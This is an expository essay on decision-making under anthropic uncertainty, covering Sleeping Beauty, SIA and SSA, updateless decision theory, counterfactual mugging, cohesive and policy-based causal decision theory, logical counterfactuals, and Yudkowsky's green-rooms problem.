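# Deciding without knowing which universe one is in: updateless and policy-level choice under anthropic uncertainty

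## Choosing without knowing which world one is in

An agent faces anthropic uncertainty when its evidence fits several possible worlds, or several positions inside one world, and the number of agents with that evidence may differ from world to world. Philosophers and game theorists have asked how probable such an agent should think each world is, and what it should do. In ordinary problems, the agent weights the value of each outcome by its probability and picks the act with the highest total. When agents can be copied or lose their memories, theorists disagree about how to get from probabilities to a choice, and they have developed two rival methods. In the first, the agent updates on everything it knows, including its own existence, and takes the best act. In the second, it follows the plan that looked best before it had any evidence.

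### Sleeping Beauty and the incubator

Most of the debate starts from a puzzle that Elga (2000) put to philosophers in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and in between they give her a drug that erases her memory of the Monday waking. The wakings feel the same to her, and she knows the arrangement in advance. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

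One answer is 1/2, because Beauty gave heads that probability on Sunday, knew she would wake, and learned nothing new by waking. The other is 1/3, because over many repetitions only a third of all wakings would follow heads. Elga defends 1/3 without appealing to repetitions. Beauty could be in one of three situations: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour either day, so the two tails situations are equally likely. Now suppose the researchers toss the coin only after the Monday waking, which should make no difference to her. If she then learned that it was Monday, she should give heads a probability of 1/2, because the coin is fair and nobody has tossed it yet. So heads and Monday is as likely as tails and Monday. All three situations are therefore equally likely, and since the coin lands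 heads in only one of them, the probability of heads is 1/3.

Beauty faces two kinds of uncertainty. Heads-and-Monday and tails-and-Monday belong to different possible worlds, whereas tails-and-Monday and tails-and-Tuesday are different days in the same world. Even a complete description of the tails world would leave her unsure which day it is. Philosophers call beliefs about one's position within a world self-locating, and represent them with "centred worlds", each of which is a possible world plus a marked person and time.

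*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) takes the incubator version of the problem from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A coin toss determines whether one person or two identical people are created, in separate and identical rooms. Each of them knows the set-up but not how the coin fell. As in Sleeping Beauty, there is one observer on heads and two on tails. But nobody in this version exists before the toss, as Beauty does on Sunday, so a person in one of these rooms has no earlier credence to keep and no earlier self who could have made a plan. An outsider who exists in neither world can still give each a probability of 1/2, and Armstrong calls probabilities of this kind non-anthropic.

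### Policies and the view from before

A policy is a rule that assigns an act, or a probability of each act, to every observation the agent might make. Beauty can't tell her wakings apart, so her policy must assign the same thing to all of them. She can plan to accept a bet whenever she wakes, or to accept it with probability 0.3 each time, but she can't plan to accept on Monday and refuse on Tuesday.

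The ex ante value of a policy is its expected utility under the probabilities held before the observation:

V(π) = Σ P(w) · U(w, π)

The sum runs over worlds w, P(w) is the prior probability of w, and U(w, π) is the total utility that results in w if the agent follows policy π wherever it makes a choice. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes the ex ante optimal policy as the one the agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier, possibly hypothetical time. Since nobody needs to have actually occupied that earlier standpoint, the notion can be used in the incubator, but one can still ask why a person in one of the rooms should care about it.

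An updating agent conditions on what it observes and then takes the act with the highest expected utility. An updateless agent picks the policy with the highest ex ante value and keeps following it after the observation.

### Three rules for belief

To update, the agent needs a rule for turning "I observe this" into probabilities of worlds. Let n(w) be the number of observers in world w who have the agent's evidence, and let N(w) be the number of observers in w who belong to the agent's reference class, meaning the group it treats itself as a random member of. In Sleeping Beauty each waking counts as one observer. The main rules are these, with each set of weights rescaled to sum to 1:

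- Self-indication assumption (SIA): P(w | evidence) ∝ P(w) · n(w)
- Self-sampling assumption (SSA): P(w | evidence) ∝ P(w) · n(w)/N(w)
- SSA with the minimal reference class: P(w | evidence) ∝ P(w) if n(w) > 0, and 0 otherwise

The minimal class contains only observers with exactly the agent's evidence. N(w) then equals n(w), so the fraction is always 1 and the update only rules out worlds in which nobody has that evidence.

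The essay *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* traces the difference between SIA and ordinary SSA to how likely one was to exist. Ordinary SSA follows from assuming that if a world contains suitable observers, one was bound to be among them, so only the share n(w)/N(w) matters. SIA follows from assuming that a world with more observers gave one more chances to exist, so the share is multiplied by N(w), which leaves n(w).

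For Beauty, n is 1 if the coin lands heads and 2 if it lands tails. Under SIA the weights are 1/2 · 1 and 1/2 · 2, so the probability of heads is 1/3. Under SSA, with the wakings in the experiment as the reference class, every member of the class has Beauty's evidence in both worlds, so the weights are equal and the probability of heads is 1/2. The minimal class also gives 1/2, since her evidence rules out neither world.

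SSA gives 1/2 only because of that choice of reference class. If the class also includes k bystanders in each world, who know they are not Beauty, the share of observers with her evidence becomes 1/(1 + k) on heads and 2/(2 + k) on tails, and the probability of heads is (2 + k)/(4 + 3k). This is 1/2 with no bystanders and about 0.35 with ten, and it approaches 1/3 as k grows. Armstrong calls this shift towards SIA's answer puzzling, because the boundary of the class can seem arbitrary.

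A recent argument about dreams relies on the same sensitivity. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, imagines that Beauty has a lucid dream early on both Monday and Tuesday, whichever way the coin lands. While dreaming, she has no evidence about how the coin landed, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2. She also cannot tell which day it is, so all four combinations of coin and day are possible. If she spreads her credence evenly over them, each gets 1/4. When the researchers wake her, she can rule out heads-and-Tuesday, and ordinary conditioning lowers her credence in heads to 1/3. A defender of 1/2 can reply that the original Beauty does not dream, but Ackermans answers that the original description never excluded dreams. The reply is also awkward because it makes Beauty's credence on waking depend on whether she was dreaming beforehand.

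### What the names cover

The same rules go by different names in philosophy and in game theory. Game theorists call SIA, the thirder's rule, "generalised thirding", and the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had earlier called it "consistency". Cooper and colleagues treat these three rules as one. They coincide here because the game-theoretic formula uses the expected number of times the agent reaches each position, which is the same as SIA's probability-weighted count of observers. Bostrom used "SIA" for a supplement to SSA, so what most authors now call SIA is his SIA and SSA combined. Game theorists call the minimal-reference-class rule "generalised double halving", and Piccione and Rubinstein called it "z-consistency".

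"Halfing" is a looser word, because halfers do not all share a method. As *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) stresses, "halfing" and "thirding" name methods of calculation, which produce other fractions in other cases. Ackermans counts thirders as the majority of published positions and divides most of the rest into Lewisian halfers, after the philosopher David Lewis, and double halfers. If the researchers tell Beauty that it is Monday, a Lewisian halfer conditions on the news and moves to 2/3 for heads, while a double halfer stays at 1/2.

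Conitzer's *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (2015) gives an example with two coins in which the rules disagree. Beauty now wakes on both days for certain. On Monday she sees the result of one fair coin and on Tuesday the result of another, and she cannot tell the coins apart or remember the earlier waking. If she wakes and sees heads, the minimal class rules out only the world with two tails. Three equally likely worlds remain, and the coins match in one of them, so the probability of a match is 1/3. It is also 1/3 if she sees tails. So on Sunday Beauty thinks a match has probability 1/2 while knowing that she will think 1/3 on Monday, whatever she sees. Conitzer regards this as a decisive objection to the rule.

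| Rule | Heads, on waking | Heads, on learning it is Monday | Coins match, on seeing heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| SSA, all wakings in the class | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| SSA, minimal class | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

SSA with all the wakings in the reference class handles this example but fails on a similar one. Suppose the researchers let Beauty sleep through any day whose coin landed tails. Her experience on a heads day is unchanged, yet under this form of SSA her credence in a match falls from 1/2 to 1/3. SIA gives 1/2 in both versions of the experiment. As a rule for belief, SIA handles these small cases best.

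### Why a credence does not fix a bet

Suppose the researchers offer Beauty the same bet each time she wakes. She gains h if the coin landed heads and t if it landed tails, where a negative number is a loss. Suppose also that she cares equally about money won on either day, an assumption that becomes important later. If the coin landed tails, they offer the bet twice. Should she count one payoff of t or two?

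Her credence in heads does not settle this, because the answer also depends on how she regards the choices of her copies, the other instances of her with the same evidence and the same way of deciding. Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act by what it causes. Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an act by what one would expect on learning that one had chosen it. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, explain how the two differ in cases like Beauty's. When a CDT agent considers changing its act, it holds fixed what it does at every other point it cannot tell apart from the current one, whereas an EDT agent assumes that it makes the same change at all of them.

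A causal Beauty therefore counts t once, and an evidential Beauty counts it twice. Under either version of SSA, which gives heads a probability of 1/2, accepting has the following advantage over refusing.

| Decision rule and belief rule | Advantage of accepting | Win 3 on heads, lose 2 on tails | Lose 3 on heads, win 1 on tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with SIA | (h + 2t)/3 | refuse | refuse |
| EDT with SSA | (h + 2t)/2 | refuse | refuse |
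| CDT with SSA | (h + t)/2 | accept | refuse |
| EDT with SIA | (h + 4t)/3 | refuse | accept |

The first two rows always have the same sign, so those two Beauties accept exactly the same bets, even though one assigns heads a probability of 1/3 and the other 1/2. Armstrong concludes that nobody could work out a Beauty's probabilities or her decision theory from her actions alone. The ex ante value of a policy of accepting is 1/2 · h + 1/2 · 2t, which is the same as the second row, so both Beauties do what the best policy requires. The other two go wrong in opposite directions. The causal halfer gives the second tails payoff too little weight, and the evidential thirder counts the extra waking twice, once in her credence and again in her payoff.

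The causal halfer's error grows with the number of wakings. If tails brought a hundred wakings, she would still calculate an expected gain of 1/2 from the first bet each time, so she would keep accepting and lose 200 on tails against a gain of 3 on heads. An evidential halfer would refuse. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), which defends the halfer position, likewise argues that with EDT, Beauty can comfortably turn down a similar bet whether she wakes twice or a hundred times. In defence of the causal view, if today is Tuesday, nothing she does now can change Monday's decision. The evidential reply, following the calculation in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017), is that if she accepts now and the coin landed tails, she has accepted, or will accept, on the other day too.

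CDT with SIA generally matches EDT with SSA, but there are exceptions, including one in the two-coin case. Suppose that whenever Beauty sees heads, she is offered a bet that wins 2 if the coins match and loses 3 if they differ. Under CDT with SIA, the advantage of accepting is 1/2 · 2 − 1/2 · 3, which is negative. An evidential Beauty who links her choice only to wakings where she sees the same thing will count the win twice, because she sees heads on both days if both coins land heads. With the minimal reference class, her total is 1/3 · 4 − 2/3 · 3, which is also negative. With all wakings in the class, it is 1/2 · 4 − 1/2 · 3, which is positive, so she accepts a bet whose ex ante value is −1/2. Here EDT agrees with the best policy when SSA uses the minimal class, even though that version of SSA looked worse as a rule for belief.

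Another exception arises when a change helps only if every copy makes it. Tewolde and colleagues describe a game in which a player following a certain plan could do better only by departing from it at two indistinguishable points. Departing at just one point never wins the large prize, so a CDT agent with SIA beliefs sees no improvement, while an EDT agent sees one because it expects that if it departs at one point, it will also depart at the other.

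An updateless agent does not need to settle the dispute between halfers and thirders. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* observes that the choice of anthropic rule makes no difference to what such an agent does, because the formula for ex ante value uses the prior probability of each world and no self-locating credence. The essay still favours updating. It argues that once Beauty is awake, the coin has landed one way, and she has no reason to give weight to a world that does not exist. The question is whether an agent in her position should take the act that is best by its updated beliefs or the act that belongs to the best policy.

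## Choosing a whole policy before taking account of evidence

An agent can use the formula for ex ante value to rank policies only if it can work out U(w, π), the utility that each policy would produce in each world. In August 2009 the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed a way to do this in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009), a post on the forum LessWrong. Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI that can read its own code. The approach became known as updateless decision theory (UDT).

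### Dai's procedure

The agent is a program, S. Its input X is a string of bits containing everything it remembers and perceives, and its output Y is its decision. The worlds are also programs, P1, P2 and so on. A world that contains the agent calls S as a subroutine wherever the agent has to decide something. Each world program has an execution history, which is the full record of what happens when it runs. E1 is the history of P1, E2 is the history of P2, and so on. The agent has a utility function U over lists that contain one history for each world program.

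When S receives X, it does the following:

1. It takes a candidate output Y and supposes that S returns Y on input X.
2. It looks through the world programs for every place where they call S with input X, and for anything else that depends on what S returns for X.
3. It forms a probability distribution P_Y over the possible lists of execution histories, given that supposition.
4. It calculates the expected utility of Y, which is Σ P_Y(⟨E1, E2, …⟩) · U(⟨E1, E2, …⟩).
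5. It repeats this for every candidate and returns the output with the highest total.

The second step also includes effects that don't depend on direct calls to S. Suppose a world program never calls S but contains a subroutine S′, written differently, that always gives the same output as S for the same input. If S returns Y, S′ does too, so the agent's choice affects how that program runs. Dai calls these effects logical consequences. They also include effects through looser links, such as a subroutine that returns only the first bit of S's output.

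The utility function U supplies the prior. If the agent's preferences about one world do not depend on what happens in another, U is a weighted sum of utilities, one for each world, and the weights act as prior probabilities. The total in step 4 is then the ex ante value from the previous section, calculated for one output at a time.

In Sleeping Beauty, the heads program calls S once and the tails program calls it twice with the same input. If S returns "accept", it does so at all three calls, so the total in step 4 is the ex ante value of accepting. S does not need to determine which of the three calls it is answering.

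### Why no world drops out

An updating agent that observes X gives probability zero to every world in which it would not have observed X, and rescales the probabilities of the rest. In Dai's procedure, the weights on the world programs stay the same, and S uses the input to identify which of its outputs it is choosing.

The agent can still ignore many worlds. If a program never calls S with input X, and nothing else in it depends on what S returns for X, it adds the same amount to the total for every candidate Y, so leaving it out doesn't change the ranking. But some worlds in which the agent never observes X still depend on what it would do if it did, so the calculation must include them.

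The standard example is counterfactual mugging, which Nesov (2009) described in *Counterfactual Mugging* a few months before Dai's post. Omega, an honest being that predicts people's choices very well, tosses a fair coin. If it lands one way, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands the other way, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid when asked. The agent first hears of the arrangement when Omega asks for the money, after the toss, so it had no chance to commit to paying in advance. A reader of the post pointed out that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported a similar case in 2007.

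Dai writes the case as a short program. The agent starts with a balance of 100. On heads, the program calls S with the input "heads" and subtracts 100 if S agrees to pay. On tails, it never asks S for anything. It runs a prediction of what S would return for the input "heads", and adds 10,000 if the prediction is that S would pay. With a perfect predictor, the final balances are these:

| Output of S for the input "heads" | Balance on heads | Balance on tails | Ex ante value |
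|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0 | 10,100 | 5,050 |
| Refuse | 100 | 100 | 100 |

An updating agent that has seen heads considers only the first column of balances and keeps its 100. Dai's agent pays, because it still gives the tails world a weight of 1/2 and the prediction in that world depends on what S returns for "heads". Whether paying is rational once the coin has landed is a separate dispute.

The predictor only has to be slightly better than chance for paying to be the better policy. Let q be the probability that it predicts payment from an agent that would pay, and r the probability that it predicts payment from one that would refuse. Paying costs 100 in half of the cases and raises the expected reward by 10,000 · (q − r) in the other half, so paying is better whenever q − r exceeds 0.01.

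Some of Nesov's readers objected that one could imagine predictors other than Omega. One proposed "No-mega", which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega with probability 1 − p. A policy of paying Omega yields $4,950 · (1 − p) on average, and a policy of refusing yields $10,000 · p, so refusing is better once p is above about 0.33. An updateless agent would apply this result even after meeting Omega, because it still counts the world in which it meets No-mega. The advice to pay therefore depends on a prior in which predictors that reward payers outweigh those that reward refusers.

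### How ordinary updating reappears

Dai's agent never conditions on its evidence, yet it often behaves as if it had. His example is an urn with five red and five white balls. A program draws them one at a time without replacement. Before each draw, it gives the agent, S, the colours drawn so far, and S returns a probability p that the next ball is red. S scores log₂ p if the ball is red and log₂(1 − p) if it is white, and it aims to maximize its average total score over all possible orders of drawing the balls.

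S's output p for the input "red, red" affects the average score only in runs that begin with two red balls. In those runs, three of the remaining eight balls are red, so the third ball is red 3/8 of the time. The part of the average score that depends on p is therefore proportional to 3/8 · log₂ p + 5/8 · log₂(1 − p), which is highest at p = 3/8. A Bayesian who conditioned on the first two draws would give the same answer. In Dai's sample run, the predictions start at 1/2, 4/9 and 3/8, and they reach 0 after the last red ball is drawn.

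The same reasoning applies whenever the agent makes one observation in each world and what happens there depends only on how it responds to that observation. Its response a to observation x then contributes Σ P(w) · U(w, a) to the ex ante value, where the sum runs over the worlds in which it observes x. A Bayesian divides this sum by the total probability of those worlds, which is the same for every a, so the division does not change which response is best. This argument fails in counterfactual mugging because the payoff on tails depends on how the agent would respond to heads.

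### The fault Dai found in 2010

The 2009 procedure searches for the best output for the input it has received. Dai had assumed that outputs chosen separately would together form the best overall strategy. In 2010 he found a case where they do not. Omega copies an agent, tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2, and asks each to choose A or B. The copies cannot communicate. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same.

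Copy 1 must work out what its choice implies about copy 2's. It might conclude that if S returns A for input 1, it also returns A for input 2. By symmetry, choosing B would then imply that copy 2 chooses B, so both options look worthless. Or it might conclude that its choosing A implies that copy 2 chooses B. By symmetry, its choosing B would then imply that copy 2 chooses A, so both options look worth $10. In either case, copy 1 has no reason to prefer one option, and might break the tie by choosing the first one listed, A. But copy 2 would reason the same way and also choose A, so they would get nothing.

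Dai's repair, known as UDT1.1, is to choose the entire mapping from inputs to outputs at once. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out both versions formally. In the original, the agent with input X picks the Y that maximises

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

where E is a list of execution histories, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability that E occurs if the agent returns Y on receiving X. In the revision, the agent considers every mapping f that it might be implementing, and picks the one that maximises

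EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

The agent then returns f(X) for its actual input X. It can do the whole maximisation before it has any input, and it uses the input only to select which entry to read. A comment under Dai's original post had already suggested a similar procedure, in which the agent imagines that its creator had time to write a giant table with the best output for every possible input, and then returns the entry for the input it has received.

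In the copying case there are four mappings. Two give both inputs the same output and earn nothing. The other two give them different outputs and earn $10 for each copy. These two tie, but the copies run the same code, so they break the tie in the same way, perhaps by choosing "1 gives A, 2 gives B". Each copy then gives the output assigned to its own input, so they choose differently.

The repair is limited by how quickly the number of mappings grows. With two possible outputs, ten inputs allow 1,024 mappings and thirty allow more than a billion. The repair also relies on both copies having the same code and preferences. Dai left unsolved the problem of coordination between agents that differ in either respect.

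### A simplified version

In many of the puzzles in this literature, it is clear what each policy would bring about, and nobody needs M to work it out. Benja Fallenstein, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, designed simple updateless decision theory (SUDT) for such cases. A problem in SUDT consists of a set of possible worlds with prior probabilities, the situations in which the agent might have to decide, and the acts available in each. An outcome function o(w, π) states what happens in world w if the agent follows policy π, and a utility function u ranks the outcomes. The agent picks the policy with the highest value of

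Σ P(w) · u(o(w, π))

Fallenstein's first example is a harsher counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a coin that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. The coin lands heads, and Omega asks the agent to choose between H and T. If the agent chooses H, Omega creates a benevolent AI, and if it chooses T, Omega destroys the world. Had the coin landed tails, Omega would have predicted what the agent would choose on heads, then destroyed the world if it predicted H and created the AI if it predicted T. The policy of choosing H leads to the good outcome with probability 1/1,000, and the policy of choosing T with probability 999/1,000. Under SUDT, the agent therefore chooses T, even though it knows that this will destroy the world.

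As Fallenstein noticed, the formalism makes this answer look easier than it is. The outcome function has an entry for each world and policy, but it does not record whether the agent faces the choice in that world. The entries are the same in Fallenstein's version where Omega copies the agent instead of predicting it. SUDT therefore does not mark whether a world contains a real agent or only a prediction, even if someone thinks the difference matters. This simplicity requires the person describing the problem to know in advance what every policy leads to. If Omega tosses a second coin only when the agent takes a particular act, for instance, the description of each world has to include how that coin would land.

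### Meacham's cohesive decision theory

Philosophers arrived at similar rules by thinking about agents who cannot commit themselves in advance. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) begins with a case by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne called Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes, one after another at an increasing rate. Each piece gives her utility equal to its size, starting at 1/2. If she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. Taking the current piece makes her better off whatever she does about the others, because one piece can't turn a finite number into an infinite one. So she takes them all and ends up at 1 − 10 = −9.

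Arntzenius and his co-authors conclude that Eve's trouble is that she cannot bind herself, and that this does not count against the decision theory she follows. Meacham replies that being able to bind herself would help Eve but would also change the decision problem, and a theory should give good advice in the problem she actually faces. The defence would work if no rule could do better without binding, so Meacham constructs a rule that does better without it.

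In Meacham's terms, a decision problem consists of the agent's current credences, its utilities and the acts available to it. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every possible decision problem. Its cohesive expected utility is

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) · iu(w)

Here ic stands for the agent's initial credences and iu for its initial utilities, and the colon stands for supposing, either causally or evidentially, that the agent follows the strategy CS. The agent should do whatever the best strategy prescribes for its current decision problem. For Eve, taking the first ten pieces and then stopping is worth 1 − 1/1,024. Taking eleven would be slightly better, and so on without end, so Meacham lets her follow any strategy whose value is close enough to the limit of 1.

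The agent needs neither willpower nor an earlier plan to follow this rule, so it can be used in the incubator, where the people in the rooms had no chance to plan. But it is unclear what their "initial credences" would be there. Meacham finds it arbitrary to use the first credences an agent happened to have, and prefers what he calls ur-priors, the credences the agent ought to have if it had no evidence. In a second version of the theory, the agent uses its present utilities and averages over what it now thinks its initial credences might have been.

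Several people asked Meacham why an agent should do what seems reasonable by its initial credences instead of its current ones. He answers that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by current credences, the question assumes the theory he is arguing against. He adds that the agent's evidence still counts, since a strategy can prescribe different acts for different current credences. He says his own theory is justified to the extent that its prescriptions are intuitively correct. This gives little reason to accept it to anyone who finds it obvious that one should keep the $100 in counterfactual mugging.

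### Policy-based causal decision theory

Dai and Meacham both evaluate policies with probabilities that leave out the agent's evidence. Barnett's Oxford thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, shows that comparing policies does not require this. Barnett proposes policy-based causal decision theory, which represents a decision problem as a graph with arrows from causes to effects. The graph has separate nodes for the agent's policy and its act, with arrows from the policy to the act and to any prediction of the act. An ordinary causal decision theorist imagines setting the act and follows the arrows forward from there, which leaves the prediction unchanged. Barnett's agent imagines setting the policy, so the prediction changes along with the act.

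In Barnett's version of counterfactual mugging, a psychologist asks for $5 if a coin lands tails and gives $1,000,000 on heads to anyone he predicts would have paid on tails. Suppose the agent has seen tails. If it evaluates the policy of paying with the coin fixed at tails, the policy loses $5, but if it treats the coin as undecided, the policy has an expected value of $499,997.50. The agent is comparing policies in both cases, and the results differ because only the second calculation leaves out what it has seen.

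Barnett takes the second option. The agent should ignore observations of anything that happened after its policy came into existence and before it acts. He dates the policy from the earliest physical thing that implements the agent's decision procedure, such as an AI's original source code. If the coin fell before that code existed, his rule does not require the agent to ignore it, whereas Dai's procedure treats the coin the same way whenever it fell. The difference matters for the incubator, where the coin is tossed before the people are created.

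Barnett also answers three objections to choosing by policy. One is that an agent cannot choose its policy, because its policy makes it the agent it is. He replies that a policy is only a collection of pairs, each of a decision problem and an act, so an agent that can freely choose its act in each problem can also choose its policy. Another objection is that asking what would happen if one had a different policy changes the problem. He replies that the theory still ranks the acts available in the original problem, and only calculates their value differently.

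The third objection is that the theory requires an agent to act as if it had made a commitment even when it may not have. Barnett tests this with an example developed from a suggestion by the philosopher Hilary Greaves. A gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent. Last year the agent could have registered in advance for a $100 discount, and it now assigns probability p to having done so. Registering and then joining is the best complete plan, with a gain of $50. But the expected value of joining now, in dollars, is 50p − 50(1 − p) = 100p − 50, so the agent should join only if p is at least 1/2. If a theory required the agent to carry out its part of the best plan, the agent would have to join however small p was.

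To avoid this, Barnett treats two policies as different only if they prescribe different acts in the problem the agent now faces. "Join" and "don't join" are then the only options, and the agent remains uncertain whether it registered. He argues that this is not ad hoc, since an agent that is unsure whether it registered is treating that earlier act as something its present choice does not settle. But the fix causes a problem in Dai's copying case. Copies 1 and 2 face different decision problems, so a policy for copy 1 would not specify what copy 2 does, and the difficulty that led Dai to revise his procedure would return. Meacham's strategies avoid this because they cover every decision problem.

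Barnett also discusses a related worry. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a robber threatens a man's children to make him open a safe, and the man takes a drug that makes him too irrational to respond to threats. Most people would say that taking the drug was rational but that what he did afterwards was irrational. Barnett's theory does not allow this verdict, because it implies that taking the drug and acting on its effects are both rational if together they make up the best policy.

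| Theory | What the agent compares | Probabilities it uses | How it works out consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai, 2009 | outputs for the input received | fixed weights on world programs | "mathematical intuition" |
| Dai, 2010 | mappings from all inputs to outputs | fixed weights on world programs | "mathematical intuition" |
| SUDT | policies | prior over worlds | the problem supplies them |
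| Meacham | strategies for all decision problems | initial credences | causal or evidential supposition |
| Barnett | policies that differ in the present act | current credences, without what it saw after its policy existed | causal effects of the policy |

### The consequences of a mathematical fact

Dai calls his method for judging what would follow from an output a "mathematical intuition subroutine", and assumes for now that the agent has one. McAllister's formulas require only that M gives probabilities that add up to 1, and don't specify how M computes them. Such a method is hard to specify because S is a fixed program, so what it returns for a given input is a mathematical fact, like the sum of two numbers. If S in fact returns "refuse", then assuming that it returns "pay" leads to a contradiction, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. Yet to compare the two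 options, the agent needs to know what would happen if S returned each of them. Statements about what would follow from a false mathematical claim are called logical counterfactuals in this literature.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) examines two ways of making sense of them. One is to add the agent's algorithm as a node in a graph like Barnett's, with arrows to every physical system that runs it. If two identical agents play a game against each other, that node then determines both of their moves. But Soares and Fallenstein know of no general method for deciding where the arrows go when an opponent runs the same algorithm in another programming language, copies the agent's move 80% of the time, or acts on a rough model of how the agent thinks.

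The other way is to search for proofs. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each one, it looks for a policy such that a standard system of arithmetic proves "if the algorithm returns this policy, this outcome follows". It takes the first policy for which it finds a proof. Soares and Fallenstein show how this goes wrong with an algorithm that always returns "Low", in a world where High, Med and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1. Arithmetic can prove that this algorithm never returns "Med", so it can also prove "if the algorithm returns Med, the outcome is worth 3", because the first half of that statement is false. The search may then pick Med as the best policy, even though Med would lead to an outcome worth only 2.

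An agent that uses the search to make its own choice is safer. If it proved that it would not choose some policy, it could also prove that this policy led to the best outcome, and would therefore choose that policy. This would contradict the first proof, so no such proof exists if arithmetic is consistent. But the method needs unlimited power to check for proofs, and it cannot handle worlds where a policy makes a good outcome likely without guaranteeing it.

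Barnett takes the contradiction as a reason to avoid logical counterfactuals altogether and rely on causes. Soares and Fallenstein argue that causes are not enough, with a case they call retro blackmail. A researcher who has a copy of an AI's original source code can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if the code shows that the AI would pay. The AI can modify itself so that it always refuses. Soares and Fallenstein say that, on a causal theory, the AI gains nothing by doing so, because nothing it does now can affect the copy. Barnett replies that his policy node stands for the original source code, which is a cause of both the researcher's prediction and the AI's behaviour, so his agent would modify itself.

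The two approaches still disagree about copies with no common origin, an important difference for agents whose copies may live in separate worlds. Barnett imagines a professor who writes a decision algorithm on a whiteboard, and two students who each build an agent from it. That algorithm causes both agents' behaviour, so each agent's policy also covers the other agent. In a second case, the professor only asks each student to build an agent with their favourite decision theory, and by chance they write the same algorithm. No single design causes both agents' choices, so Barnett's theory treats the agents as independent. Dai's procedure treats the two cases alike, because two programs that always give the same output are logically linked however they came about.

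Later work has kept the logical link and tried to define it. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, present functional decision theory, in which an agent asks which output of its decision function would lead to the best outcome. The theory depends on what they call subjunctive dependence, which holds between different implementations of the same function. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* describes the open problem as finding out which processes subjunctively depend on which others. *Operationalizing FDT* tries to define a logical version of Barnett's operation on a causal graph, in which one sets a node and follows the arrows forward.

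*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* argues for a different solution, in which the value an agent expects from an act should equal its expected value conditional on taking that act, as in EDT. The post acknowledges that this leads to foolish behaviour in a case called Troll Bridge, and it suggests possible ways out but does not fully work them out. Kocurek is more optimistic in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, arguing that the problem arises only under a strong assumption that seldom fits human beings. The assumption may fit artificial agents, but he argues that the problem can be solved even for them. Which solution is best remains open.

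This gap doesn't affect the verdicts in the simplest cases. Beauty runs the same procedure on the same input at both tails wakings, and the predictor in counterfactual mugging is reliable by stipulation, so everyone can agree on what follows from each policy. The gap matters more when an agent shares its world with others who reason similarly but not identically, because the agent then has to know how far its own choice determines theirs.

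## When updated beliefs recommend breaking the best plan

Beauty can update and still follow the best policy if she pairs the right rule for belief with the right rule for decision. In 2009 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky devised a case in which updating seems to make an agent abandon a plan it had good reason to adopt. He concluded that an agent able to rewrite itself would stop updating on evidence of this kind.

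### The green rooms

An experimenter tosses a fair coin and makes 20 identical copies of an agent. On heads, 18 copies wake in green rooms and 2 in red rooms. On tails, 2 wake in green rooms and 18 in red. The experimenter then offers a bet to every copy in a green room. If they all accept, the experimenter makes one paperclip on heads and destroys three on tails. If they all refuse, nothing happens. The copies care only about having as many paperclips as possible in existence.

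Before the toss, the policy of accepting is worth 1/2 · 1 − 1/2 · 3 = −1, so the agent should plan to refuse. But heads puts 18 of the 20 copies in green rooms and tails only 2, so a copy that wakes in a green room raises its probability for heads to 0.9. If it assumes that the other green copies will answer as it does, accepting is worth 0.9 · 1 − 0.1 · 3 = +0.6. The agent wants its copies to refuse, but it can work out in advance that each copy that gets the offer will see a reason to accept.

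Yudkowsky first stated the problem in terms of money. The green copies decide whether to give $1 to every copy in a green room and take $3 from every copy in a red one. *Anthropical Paradoxes are Paradoxes of Probability Theory* (Ape in the coat, 2023) reproduces his expected values for accepting, −$20 as a plan and +$5.60 for a copy that has seen green. The conflict remains in the paperclip version, where the payoff on heads is 1 however many copies are in green rooms. It therefore doesn't depend on a copy counting the green copies in both its credence and the payoff, as the money version might suggest because its winnings grow with their number.

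SIA and ordinary SSA give the same probability here because both worlds contain twenty copies. SSA with the minimal reference class gives 1/2, since somebody sees green in either world.

| Combination | Heads, on seeing green | Value of accepting | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT with SIA | 0.9 | +0.6 | accept |
| EDT with SSA, all copies in the class | 0.9 | +0.6 | accept |
| EDT with SSA, minimal class | 1/2 | −1 | refuse |
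| CDT with any of these rules | 0.9 or 1/2 | depends on the other copies | either |
| Updateless | not needed | −1 | refuse |

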